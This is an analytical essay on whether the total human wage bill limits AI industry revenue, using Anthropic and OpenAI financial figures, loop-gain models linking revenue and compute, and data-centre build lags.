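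*Firm Data on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) found that executives reported little effect on their firms' productivity over the past three years but expected sizable gains. The Atlanta Fed puts the expected gain in the US at 2.25% on average over the next three years. A firm with a $100 million payroll that used this gain only to save labour could spend up to about $2.25 million a year on AI without losing money. Executives may well be underestimating what later models will do, but if they are right, growth in spending will slow even after most firms have adopted AI.

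## The human wage bill as a ceiling on AI revenue

A firm that uses AI only to save labour has no reason to spend more on it than the labour costs. The same reasoning, applied to every employer at once, suggests a ceiling on what the whole AI industry can earn. The wage bill is the total paid to human workers in an occupation, a country or the world, and the argument that it limits AI revenue has four premises:

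1. Before broad automation, customers buy AI mainly to do or assist with tasks that they would otherwise pay people to do.
2. They won't pay more for a task than a person would cost.
3. AI can do only some of these tasks.
4. AI companies have to charge less than a person would, so they keep only part of the saving.

It follows that

revenue ≤ *W* × *a* × *k*

Here *W* is the wage bill and *a* is the automatable share, the part of paid work that AI can do. The captured share, *k*, is what AI companies charge for that work as a fraction of the wages it replaces. Suppose a firm pays $1 million a year in wages, AI can do 40% of the work, and AI companies charge a quarter of the wages for that work. They can then earn at most $100,000 a year from that firm.

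### How large the wage bills are

The US had 1.69 million software developers in May 2025, earning $148,100 on average, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). Multiplying the two gives a wage bill of $250 billion. The same calculation gives $3.5 trillion for managers, business and finance staff, computing staff, and architects and engineers combined. This understates US office wages because it leaves out clerks and lawyers. All US employees earned about $10.8 trillion in total.

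The world's wage bill is harder to estimate, but a rough figure is enough here. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, calculate that $100 billion of revenue would take about six years to reach the size of the world economy if it tripled every year. That implies an economy of around $100 trillion. If workers receive half of it, the world wage bill is about $50 trillion.

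Labour's share of income has been falling slowly. *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers' share of wealth* (UN News, 2024) reports International Labour Organization estimates that labour income grew by 53%, five percentage points less than productivity over the same period. A gap of that size would lower a 50% labour share to about 48%.

The table shows the ceiling for two invented cases. In the low case, AI can do 20% of the work and AI companies charge 20% of the wages. In the high case, both shares are 50%.

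| Workers | Wage bill | Low ceiling | High ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| US software developers | $250 billion | $10 billion | $62 billion |
| US managers, business, computing and engineering staff | $3.5 trillion | $140 billion | $880 billion |
| All US employees | $10.8 trillion | $430 billion | $2.7 trillion |
| All workers worldwide | about $50 trillion | $2 trillion | $12.5 trillion |

The US figures omit self-employed people, overtime pay and the cost of benefits such as health insurance. Employers save those costs too when they need fewer staff, so the true US ceilings are somewhat higher.

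### How soon revenue could reach the ceiling

Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. OpenAI's was $50 billion at the end of November and had hardly changed in two months, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Together the two companies were therefore earning about $131 billion a year. (The sum is slightly generous, because OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, counts only its own cut of sales made through cloud platforms.)

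That is more than half of what US software developers earn, but only 0.26% of the world wage bill. If revenue multiplies by *G* each year, the time it takes to reach a target is

years = ln(target / $131 billion) / ln *G*

| Growth per year | 1% of world wages ($500 billion) | 10% of world wages ($5 trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.9 years | 5.3 years |
| 3-fold | 1.2 years | 3.3 years |
| 10-fold | 0.6 years | 1.6 years |

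These times aren't very sensitive to the size of the wage bill. If it were $60 trillion instead of $50 trillion, revenue would take two months longer to reach either target at threefold growth, and three months longer at twofold growth.

They are much more sensitive to the growth rate, which has varied a lot. The two companies' combined revenue grew 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and You and Bye estimate that it grew at an annual rate of 7.5-fold over the first part of 2026. Growth then slowed to an annual rate of between two- and threefold, with revenue rising from $105 billion in August to about $131 billion in the autumn. At that rate, revenue would reach 10% of world wages in roughly four years.

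OpenAI's revenue recently stalled at about a thousandth of the world wage bill, while Anthropic added $10 billion to its run rate in October alone. Hindustan Times attributes much of OpenAI's trouble to the poor reception of its latest model, GPT-6.2. A company's revenue can stall because customers prefer other products, even when the industry has plenty of work left to sell, so the slowdown is not a sign that the ceiling is near.

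### What happens to growth near the ceiling

Revenue would probably slow down well before it reached the ceiling, because AI companies would sell to the easiest customers first. A simple way to model this is to let *M* be the ceiling and *u* the revenue that companies would earn without one:

*R* = *M* × *u* / (*M* + *u*)

Revenue is close to *u* when *u* is small compared with *M*, and levels off just below *M* when *u* is much larger. The next table starts from $131 billion and assumes *u* triples every year.

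| Years from late 2026 | No ceiling | $2 trillion ceiling | $12.5 trillion ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.39 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.38 trillion |
| 2 | $1.2 trillion | $0.77 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| 3 | $3.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $2.8 trillion |
| 4 | $10.6 trillion | $1.7 trillion | $5.8 trillion |
| 5 | $31.8 trillion | $1.9 trillion | $9.0 trillion |

With the low ceiling, revenue grows 2.6-fold in the first year, 2.2-fold in the second and 1.7-fold in the third. With the high ceiling, growth doesn't slow to 1.7-fold until the fifth year. The high ceiling is more than six times the low one, but it delays the slowdown by only about 20 months. People who disagree about how much work AI can do may therefore expect growth to slow at around the same time, if they agree on how fast revenue would grow without a ceiling.

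The loop gain falls as growth slows. As with any logistic S-curve, it equals the starting gain, θ<sub>0</sub>, times the fraction of the ceiling not yet reached, 1 − *R*/*M*. With a θ<sub>0</sub> of 0.8 and the low ceiling, the gain is 0.75 at today's revenue, 0.49 after two years and 0.28 after three. A loop with constant gain θ multiplies the effect of outside trends by 1/(1 − θ), so today a year's improvement in chips would have about four times its direct effect, but after three years only 1.4 times. With a θ<sub>0</sub> of 1.2, the gain would drop below 1 in about a year, when revenue passed $330 billion.

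The table probably overstates growth close to the ceiling, because *u* keeps tripling in it. In practice, slower revenue growth would leave the companies with less money for compute than they would otherwise have had, so their models would improve more slowly.

### Spending that doesn't come out of wages

The premise that AI competes for wages fits Anthropic fairly well. bdnews24's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay by usage. OpenAI depends more on consumers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users. Many of them presumably use it for conversation or for help with cooking or homework, which they would never have paid a person for. Advertisers also pay OpenAI about $3 billion a year.

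Consumer revenue would add little to a ceiling of several trillion dollars. If all of ChatGPT's roughly 1.2 billion weekly users paid $20 a month, subscriptions would bring in about $280 billion a year. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have guessed that advertising might earn OpenAI another $100 billion. Together these would be almost three times what OpenAI and Anthropic earn now, but less than 1% of the world wage bill. That could keep the revenue loop growing fast for another year or so. Some consumer spending also replaces wages indirectly, as when a student stops paying a tutor.

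Businesses may also pay more for AI than for a person if AI does the job better or faster. A shop whose website fails on its busiest day might pay $5,000 for a repair that takes five minutes, even if a developer would charge $500 to fix it by the next morning. The most the shop would pay depends on the value of the sales it would otherwise lose, rather than on wages.

A more important objection is that cheaper work creates demand for more work. A small firm that would never pay $20,000 for a custom program might pay $2,000. If the price elasticity of demand is *e* and the price falls to a tenth, spending changes by a factor of 10<sup>*e*−1</sup>. With an elasticity of 1.3, spending on the work that US developers now do would double from $250 billion to $500 billion, and AI companies could earn more than the old wage bill. With an elasticity of 0.7, spending would halve to $125 billion.

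Customers can also give AI work that nobody was hired to do. A company might have an agent reread every contract it has signed, or test its software all night after each small change. Neither job would be worth doing at human wages, so neither appears in the wage bill.

These objections are strong against a ceiling based on one occupation's wages but much weaker against one based on the whole world's wages. Spending on software can grow to several times what developers earn today because the money can come from other parts of the economy. If AI revenue approached the world's whole wage bill, customers would have to take that money from nearly everything else they buy, unless AI also made the economy grow much faster. On the present trend, according to You and Bye, the top AI companies are less than four years from matching the annual growth of the world economy. After that, their revenue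 could keep tripling only if spending on other things shrank or the economy sped up.

### Why doing more of the work can earn less

AI companies' revenue may also be far below the ceiling, because their prices can be much lower than wages. In the Remote Labor Index, the agents' spending limits were 8% and 24% of what freelancers had charged for an average project. Those limits are only a rough guide to the share of wages that AI companies would capture, but they suggest that 50% may be too high.

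Competition could push it down further, but a company that cuts its prices doesn't always lose revenue. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue rose by almost 50% after what The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) calls "aggressive price cuts". OpenAI probably took some of that revenue from rivals.

In the extreme case, competition brings the price of a task down to the cost of the compute it uses. The captured share then falls as chips get cheaper. If compute costs fell by 30% a year, the share would roughly halve in two years for any task that kept using the same amount of compute. If the automatable share doubled from 20% to 40% over those two years, AI would be doing twice as much of the world's work for about the same money, and the ceiling would stay about where it was.

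#### The Baumol effect

The economist William Baumol noticed that work can get more expensive even when nobody gets better or worse at it. A string quartet still needs four players and half an hour to play a piece, as it did two centuries ago. But musicians now earn far more, because they would otherwise leave for jobs where rising productivity has raised pay. Spending therefore tends to shift toward industries whose productivity hardly improves, while industries that improve quickly can take a shrinking share even as they produce more.

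The work that AI companies automate could become a small part of what people pay for, which would limit their revenue. The 3.4 million registered nurses in the US earn about $345 billion a year, more than software developers earn. Suppose AI cuts the cost of software by 90%, customers want twice as much of it, and hospitals have to pay nurses 20% more to keep them. Spending on software falls from $250 billion to $50 billion, while spending on nurses rises to $414 billion. Software's share of the combined spending drops from 42% to 11%. Even if AI companies took over all of the coding, their combined revenue from it would be at most $50 billion.

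This example depends on customers wanting only twice as much software at a tenth of the price, an elasticity of 0.3. With an elasticity above 1, spending on software would rise. The Baumol effect and the growth of demand for cheaper work are therefore opposite outcomes for any one kind of task, but both can happen in the same economy. A firm may keep finding uses for cheap software, but it needs to process each invoice only once. PYMNTS describes GPT-6.1 Terra, an OpenAI model designed for invoice processing and data entry that costs half as much as two other OpenAI models. Automating such work could save customers a lot of money while adding little to OpenAI's revenue.

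Customers will spend some of what they save on work AI can't yet do. US workers in teaching, construction, and skilled healthcare occupations earn about $2.1 trillion a year, roughly a fifth of the national wage bill, and much of their work requires someone to be physically present. If their share of spending grows, the automatable share of the wage bill will shrink unless AI learns to do more of their work.

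### When better models raise the ceiling

The ceiling rises as models become able to do more kinds of work. You and Bye write that growth curves are often a series of stacked S-curves, each beginning when models pass some threshold. GPT-3 was a niche product that earned OpenAI at most tens of millions of dollars a year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised OpenAI's revenue more than tenfold in 2023, and growth then slowed to threefold in 2024. Growth in the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic later sped up again, which You and Bye tentatively link to coding agents becoming good enough around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. An S-curve fitted after the 2024 slowdown might therefore have wrongly suggested that the market was filling up.

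They also consider what would happen if models stopped improving in August 2027, after another year of fast growth had raised combined revenue above $300 billion. They think AI would still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry as more customers adopted it. If they are right, the ceiling on revenue from 2027's models is at least 2% of today's world wage bill.

A rising ceiling changes the formula for the loop gain. If 1% more compute raises the ceiling by η% (the Greek letter eta), then

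θ = θ<sub>0</sub> × (1 − *R*/*M*) + η × *R*/*M*

The gain is now a weighted average of two elasticities, shifting from θ<sub>0</sub> toward η as revenue approaches the ceiling. Suppose ten times the compute doubles the automatable share and leaves the captured share unchanged, so that η is 0.3. With a θ<sub>0</sub> of 0.8, the gain when revenue is at half the ceiling is 0.55, compared with 0.4 if the ceiling were fixed.

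When revenue is near the ceiling, the gain can stay above 1 only if ten times the compute raises the ceiling more than tenfold. Growth in the automatable share can't raise it that fast for long. If the share starts at 20%, it can only rise fivefold before AI can do everything, and by then the economy has reached broad automation. New kinds of demand could raise the ceiling further, but falling prices would lower it. A gain above 1 therefore seems unlikely to last once revenue is a large fraction of the ceiling, unless AI starts to expand the economy itself.

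A ceiling on revenue could also increase competition. The leading companies stay ahead of developers with small budgets partly by spending more on compute every year. Fogelson and colleagues point out that this requires revenue to keep up with the cost. If revenue is bounded, the gap in compute may shrink. Customers would then find it easier to switch to a cheaper model, and the captured share would fall.

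### Coding revenue as a sign of automation

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have suggested using the wage bill to predict automation rather than to limit revenue forecasts. If revenue from AI coding looked likely to exceed the combined income of all software engineers, they would take it as a sign that the automation of coding was close. In early February 2026, Claude Code's annualised revenue passed $2.5 billion, about 1% of what US developers earn. It would match their wage bill in early 2028 if it grew tenfold a year, or near the end of 2028 if it grew fivefold a year. However, Anthropic sells Claude Code worldwide, so a fair comparison would include developers in other countries and would give later dates.

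Companies probably wouldn't spend as much on AI as on engineers unless AI did a comparable amount of useful work, but it could do that work without replacing anyone. A company might spend $150,000 a year on agents for each engineer because the agents make the engineer much more productive. AI revenue from coding could then exceed engineers' wages while every engineer kept their job, and their pay might even rise.

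Revenue could also stay low even if coding were automated. If competition held prices to 5% of wages and demand didn't expand, AI could do all of US developers' work and earn only $12.5 billion a year. High revenue is therefore stronger evidence that AI is doing a lot of coding than low revenue is evidence that it isn't.

The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses revenue more cautiously. Its forecasters want to predict when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, which they define as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They extrapolate the leading company's revenue and guess how high it will be at that point, but they give more weight to coding uplift because it is clearer what level would correspond to an Automated Coder.

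Daniel, one of the forecasters, got about the same arrival date from the revenue, uplift and time horizon methods, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs for all three methods himself. The forecasters acknowledge in the update that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs.

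Comparing AI coding revenue with changes in developers' pay and employment would be more informative. If revenue rose while the wage bill fell, AI would probably be replacing developers, but if both rose, it would more likely be making them more productive. Official statistics would be slow to show the difference because the Bureau of Labor Statistics combines three years of survey responses in each estimate.

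## What company accounts show about revenue and compute

Company accounts record what an AI company earned and what it spent on compute over the same months, so they can be used to check elasticities taken from benchmarks or experiments. The most detailed accounts so far are in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. OpenAI has published much less and, according to Hindustan Times, has delayed its listing until 2027.

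### Anthropic's revenue and compute bill

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, its compute and infrastructure costs rose from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. Revenue grew 14-fold, while these costs grew 3.8-fold. Revenue per dollar spent on compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts the ratio at just under $0.70 for the last quarter of 2025, so most of the increase came in the next six months, when the ratio tripled.

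Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, according to an amended prospectus cited in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Early press reports had put it at $16.8 billion. The company's compute bill for the quarter was $9.9 billion, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026).

| Quarter | Revenue | Compute bill | Revenue per compute dollar |
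|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $1.4 billion | $2.1 billion | $0.67 |
| Q1 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.71 |

(The figures for the first quarter of 2026 come from subtracting the second quarter from the half-year. The compute bill for the third quarter of 2025 comes from working back from The Tribune's growth rate of 382%.)

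Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Anthropic's compute bill rose by $4.3 billion and its revenue by $5.4 billion, so each added dollar of compute came with only about $1.24 of added revenue. Anthropic explains that $5.0 billion of its third-quarter compute came from short-term contracts, which cost "significantly more" than its multi-year ones. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price reductions and discounts also took about $600 million off revenue between the two quarters.

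Most of Anthropic's compute spending goes to uses other than serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that serving them took at most 27% of the compute bill in the first half of 2026, down from at most 44% a year earlier. At least 66% went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, part of which belongs to the research loop. The cost of serving customers grew 2.3-fold over the year while revenue grew 14-fold, so revenue per dollar of serving cost rose from $1.14 to $6.84.

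Anthropic says customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. If so, this is the best evidence in the accounts for a strong loop. While customers are waiting, 1% more serving capacity could bring in close to 1% more revenue with the same model at the same price. A better model would add further revenue, which could put the loop gain above 1 until capacity met demand.

But a company with a long queue of customers and $6.84 of revenue for each dollar spent on serving could have earned more immediately by moving some compute from research to serving. Perhaps Anthropic expects research to earn even more later. The customers it couldn't serve may also have paid much less than its average customer, so that extra serving capacity would have earned less than $6.84 per dollar. The accounts don't show how much of the third quarter's extra compute went to serving, so they aren't enough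 to tell which explanation is right.

### Two crude elasticities

Friar published OpenAI's figures to support her claim that revenue tracks compute. She measures compute by the electrical power that the company's data centres draw, in gigawatts.

| Year | Compute | Revenue run rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 0.2 gigawatts | $2 billion |
| 2024 | about 0.6 gigawatts | $6 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 gigawatts | over $20 billion |

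A crude elasticity divides the log growth of revenue by the log growth of compute:

OpenAI, 2023 to 2025: ln 10 / ln 9.5 ≈ 1.0

Anthropic, first half of 2025 to first half of 2026: ln 14 / ln 3.8 ≈ 2.0

If these were loop gains, OpenAI would be at the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration and Anthropic far above it. But a gain of 2 implies absurdly fast growth. Under the equation for rented compute, a company whose compute grew 3.8-fold in one year would grow it about 15-fold the next year and more than 200-fold the year after. Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter of 2026 was 4.8 times what it had been a year earlier, which is fast growth but far slower than a gain of 2 would produce.

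The Anthropic figure is also unstable. The crude elasticity is 1.8 between the first and second quarters of 2026, but 0.7 between the second and third. Some of the drop reflects the price of short-term compute. Suppose short-term capacity costs twice as much as capacity under a multi-year contract, which is plausible, and Anthropic used none of it in the second quarter. The $9.9 billion spent on compute in the third quarter would then have bought only as much computing power as $7.4 billion at multi-year prices. This adjustment raises the elasticity from 0.7 to 1.3, which moves it across the threshold.

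Gigawatts understate the growth in OpenAI's computing power, because newer chips do more computation with the same electricity. Better algorithms raised effective compute further at both companies. The next table shows how much these corrections could matter if hardware delivered 1.4 times as much computation each year, per gigawatt for OpenAI and per dollar for Anthropic, and algorithms improved threefold a year.

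| Growth in compute includes | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Reported gigawatts or dollars only | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Better hardware as well | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Better hardware and better algorithms | 0.45 | 0.95 |

With both corrections, neither company is above 1. The last row may overcorrect, because it assumes that an algorithmic improvement earns a company as much as an equal increase in chips, which competition makes unlikely. The hardware correction may also be too large for Anthropic, which has recently been paying a premium for much of its capacity. Even so, the values within each column vary so much that the headline figures are weak evidence on their own.

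Part of Anthropic's growth came from a rising share of its and OpenAI's combined revenue. Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, while OpenAI's rose from just over $20 billion to about $50 billion at the end of November. Anthropic's share of the total went from about 31% to 62%. Had its share stayed the same, its run rate would be about $41 billion, half the actual figure. Some of the extra revenue may have come from customers whom OpenAI never served. If half of the 14-fold growth in the prospectus came from the rising share, the crude elasticity without that rise would be 1.4.

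A company can lose market share as quickly as it gains it. Mowshowitz connects the slower third quarter to customers' dislike of several Claude models while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them. A better model raises a company's revenue partly because it is ahead of competing models, so the revenue from the same increase in compute can vary widely from year to year.

Existing customers also had time to find more uses for AI. The Indian Express (2026) reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September, meaning that a group of customers who spent $100 a year earlier now spend about $900. Total revenue grew about 12-fold over the year to the third quarter, so if the retention figure covers all customers, those from a year earlier account for roughly three-quarters of current revenue. Many of them must have spent more because the models improved, but practice, new software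 built around Claude and colleagues copying what worked also raised spending, and the accounts don't show how much each contributed.

The timing of Anthropic's purchases also exaggerates the elasticity. The company had ordered much of its capacity well before demand arrived, so its compute bill didn't rise and fall with sales in the same quarter. Revenue per compute dollar jumped when many customers arrived, and it would drop if demand fell short of the capacity Anthropic had already ordered.

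### Revenue also causes compute

Suppose revenue at Halden, the invented AI company, triples every year because more businesses learn to use AI. Halden always spends 60% of its revenue on compute, but it would earn just as much with slightly fewer chips, so its loop gain is zero. Its compute still triples every year because its compute budget does, and dividing one growth rate by the other gives an elasticity of exactly 1.

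If prices are steady and a company reinvests a constant share of its revenue in compute, the crude elasticity is 1 whatever the loop gain is. This still holds with outside money if investors supply it in proportion to revenue. So the close match between OpenAI's compute and revenue curves could come from a simple budgeting rule rather than from compute producing revenue.

Ord accepts that Friar's numbers are real, but suspects that revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could afford. He doubts that ten times the compute in any one of those years would have brought in ten times the revenue. He suggests that OpenAI might have set its prices so that revenue kept pace with investment. A company that could charge more now but prefers to gain users has some freedom to choose its revenue curve, and investors like a smooth one. He also complains that it's unclear which uses of compute the gigawatts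 include. They may leave out research, for example, which accounted for most of Anthropic's compute.

I find no similar mystery in Anthropic's third quarter, when demand plainly caused some of the spending.

 

According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic rents short-term capacity when demand exceeds the capacity it has already ordered. In that quarter it rented $5.0 billion worth to meet demand that already existed.

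Estimating both directions of the loop from the same growth figures doesn't show how strong the loop is. Anthropic's revenue grew about twice as fast as its compute bill in log terms, so the crude elasticity of revenue to compute is about 2 and that of compute to revenue is about 0.5. Multiplying them gives a loop gain of 1, but any pair of growth rates would give the same result because each elasticity is the reciprocal of the other.

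A better test needs a change in compute that has nothing to do with demand. If a faulty power connection delayed one company's data centre by six months, researchers could compare its later revenue with that of rivals whose data centres opened on time. Anthropic's accounts may eventually allow a similar test for capability. The Indian Express reports that the company delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. Any revenue lost from the delay would reflect the missing model rather than weak demand. But the effect of one short delay would be hard to separate from everything else that affects an AI company's revenue in a year.

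### Whether revenue pays for the compute

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's compute bill was 201% of its revenue, so investors had to cover at least half of it. A year later the bill was 55% of revenue, and in the third quarter of 2026 it was 58%.

Cash flow improved as well. Tully reports that Anthropic's operations generated $3.93 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, after compute and staff costs, and that the company spent only $482 million on equipment and other capital goods. The net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year is a poor measure of cash flow, because $94.3 billion of it was an accounting charge on Anthropic's convertible notes, which are loans that investors can swap for shares. When Anthropic's valuation rises, the notes become more valuable, and accounting rules count the increase as a loss although no cash leaves the company.

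By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had used only about $10 billion of the $141 billion it raised before its listing, net of what its business brought in. Its revenue therefore now covers the ongoing cost of renting chips.

Anthropic's capital spending is tiny because cloud companies and lenders pay most of the cost of buying the chips it rents. Hindustan Times describes deals in which a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chipmaker Broadcom backs the debt. The first deal raised $35 billion, and Broadcom has announced another worth $63 billion. The two deals total about 25 times the cash that Anthropic's operations generated in half a year. This borrowing doesn't count as money Anthropic has raised, but without it Anthropic would have to find the money itself or use fewer chips.

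Some suppliers of computing power are also shareholders in the companies that buy it. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, and both sell it computing power. Google has committed another $20 billion if Anthropic meets performance targets. Such commitments can strengthen the loop because Anthropic receives more funding when it does well.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November brought in far more cash than its operations have. It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). About $79.4 billion of that goes to the company and the rest to existing shareholders, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026)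 reports a further $26 billion from business partners including Nvidia, Microsoft and Broadcom. The company's share of the listing and the partners' money total about $105 billion, which is 27 times its operating cash flow in the first half of 2026.

Share sales that grew in step with revenue would leave the loop gain unchanged, as would a loan at a fixed multiple of revenue. But valuations vary much more than revenue. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they opened at $111.50 the next day. At the higher price, the 956 million new shares would have raised another $27 billion, about seven times the half-year's operating cash flow, with no change in revenue.

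Anthropic will probably need the money from its stock market listing. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Launches $100 Billion IPO Worth $1.4 Trillion* (2026) relays a Financial Times report on forecasts by Goldman Sachs, the lead bank. Goldman expects Anthropic to use up $12.8 billion of cash in the last quarter of 2026 and $65.7 billion in 2027. It does not expect the company to generate cash over a full year again until 2030. The forecast is second-hand, but Goldman is selling the shares, so it has little reason to exaggerate how much cash Anthropic will use.

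OpenAI has depended more heavily on outside money. Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* (2025) reports that OpenAI forecast an operating loss of $74 billion for 2028, about three-quarters of its projected revenue. That implies revenue of roughly $100 billion and costs of more than $170 billion, so revenue would cover less than 60% of costs. The forecast is a year old, and OpenAI's revenue and plans have since changed, but at the time the company expected investors or lenders to keep funding much of its growth for at least three more years.

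### What Anthropic has promised to buy

Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments range from $630 billion to $807 billion, because the October prospectus left the total blank and reporters added up different contracts. Tully counts seven contracts worth $630 billion. Tom's Hardware lists amounts for Broadcom, Google, Amazon, SpaceXAI, Microsoft, Nscale and Lambda that add up to about $637 billion, so these are probably the same seven. It also includes an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for more of Google's AI chips and $20 billion for AMD chips, which brings the total to between $782 billion and $807 billion. The Indian Express cites a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion and notes that the final cost depends on how much capacity the suppliers deliver.

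Even the lower total includes money that Anthropic may never spend. Either side can cancel the SpaceXAI agreements, worth up to $120.5 billion, with 90 days' notice once their initial periods end in early 2027. Without them, the seven contracts come to about $517 billion. Tully estimates that 70% of his total is non-cancellable.

Anthropic later put its own total at $895.4 billion on 2 November and $900.9 billion on 10 November, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) and Rijo's report on the earlier filing. This is higher than the reporters' totals even though it leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion of agreements without fixed dollar commitments, which Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) mentions separately. The difference presumably comes from deals that the October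 prospectus didn't describe, later deals, and revised amounts. Google's cloud contract alone grew from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in a week.

The total is about 13 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. At the end of 2025, Asianet Newsable put OpenAI's commitments at $1.4 trillion, or 70 times its annualized revenue. But the contracts vary widely in length, and some of Anthropic's run until 2045, so yearly payments are a better guide to whether revenue can keep up.

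Anthropic owes $70.7 billion for compute in the year to September 2027, slightly more than the $68 billion of revenue it would bring in over a year at its third-quarter pace. To keep compute at 58% of revenue, it would need about $121 billion of revenue that year. The Tribune reports that about $447.5 billion of the compute commitments fall before December 2030, which leaves an average of roughly $118 billion a year after the first year. Keeping compute at 58% would then require about $200 billion of revenue a year. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) also concludes that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars for the spending to pay off, and says that demand for products such as Claude Code may be close to saturation.

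Anthropic could keep adding compute for several years after its revenue stopped growing, if its managers were willing to spend investors' money that way. It held $131.8 billion at the end of September, and the listing and private placement bring that to about $237 billion before fees. If revenue stayed at $68 billion a year, costs other than compute stayed at about $22 billion a year, and the company paid for everything it has committed to buy, it would lose about $25 billion in the first year and $73 billion a year after that. Its cash would last until some time in 2030.

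## Delays between earning revenue and using new compute

Anthropic has signed contracts for compute years ahead of its revenue because new capacity takes a long time to arrive. Money that an AI company earns today can take more than two years to produce a better model that earns money in turn. The speed of the revenue loop depends on how long new capacity takes to build and how much of that wait a company can avoid by ordering early.

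### From an order to a better model

The hardware durations in this table are estimates that Epoch AI published in September 2025.

| Stage | Duration | What can happen at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Buying tens of thousands of chips | about 6 months | construction, power connection |
| Expanding a chip factory | about 2 years | construction, power connection |
| Building a data centre | 1–2 years | chip orders, power connection |
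| Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years | chip orders |
| Installing the chips | probably under 4 months | construction of later buildings |
| Experiments | continuous | everything else |
| Training run | about 3 months | experiments for the next model |
| Testing and release | at least a month | experiments for the next model |

The venture capitalist David Cahn also estimates in *AI in 2026* that the average AI data centre takes roughly two years to build. The figure for installation is a guess based on Colossus, a data centre with more than 100,000 chips that Elon Musk's company xAI completed in 122 days. Installing chips in a finished building should take less time. For testing, Reuters reported on 7 August 2026 that OpenAI was already assessing the hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra, and the company began releasing the model on 3 September.

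Because a company can order chips, arrange power and put up the building at the same time, only the slowest of these counts:

build lag ≈ longest of (chips, power, building) + installation + training + testing

If the building takes two years, installation one month, training three months and testing one month, the lag is about two years and five months. A company could shorten the lag by training for less time, but that would mean less training compute on the same chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* suggests that competition between products encourages short runs. Runs could last more than a year if developers expected algorithms and hardware to improve more slowly than before.

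New chips can start earning money sooner if they run an existing model, since the company doesn't have to train and test a new one first. A company can also skip construction by renting a finished data centre. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), xAI couldn't make use of its first Colossus site and handed it to Anthropic.

Epoch AI estimates that the lead time is close to zero only for rentals below $30 million, but Anthropic rented $5.0 billion of short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026. One company can therefore add compute much faster than construction times suggest, as long as other companies have capacity to give up. They still have some, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Renting existing capacity doesn't increase the world's total compute.

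### What a lag does to growth

Suppose each round of the loop multiplies a company's compute by *m* and takes τ years (the Greek letter tau). In *t* years there are *t*/τ rounds, so compute multiplies by *m*<sup>*t*/τ</sup>, and

growth per year = *m*<sup>1/τ</sup>

If compute triples every round, it grows 3-fold a year when a round takes one year, 2.1-fold when it takes 18 months and 1.7-fold when it takes two years. Placing orders every month instead of once a year doesn't change these rates, because each month's revenue still buys compute that arrives τ years later.

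The lag doesn't change the loop gain, which compares one round's compute with the next round's regardless of the time between them. A company with a gain of 1.2 will accelerate whether a round takes one year or three, but with three-year rounds it will take three times as long to reach any given size. If the gain is 0.7, shortening the lag can't make growth self-sustaining.

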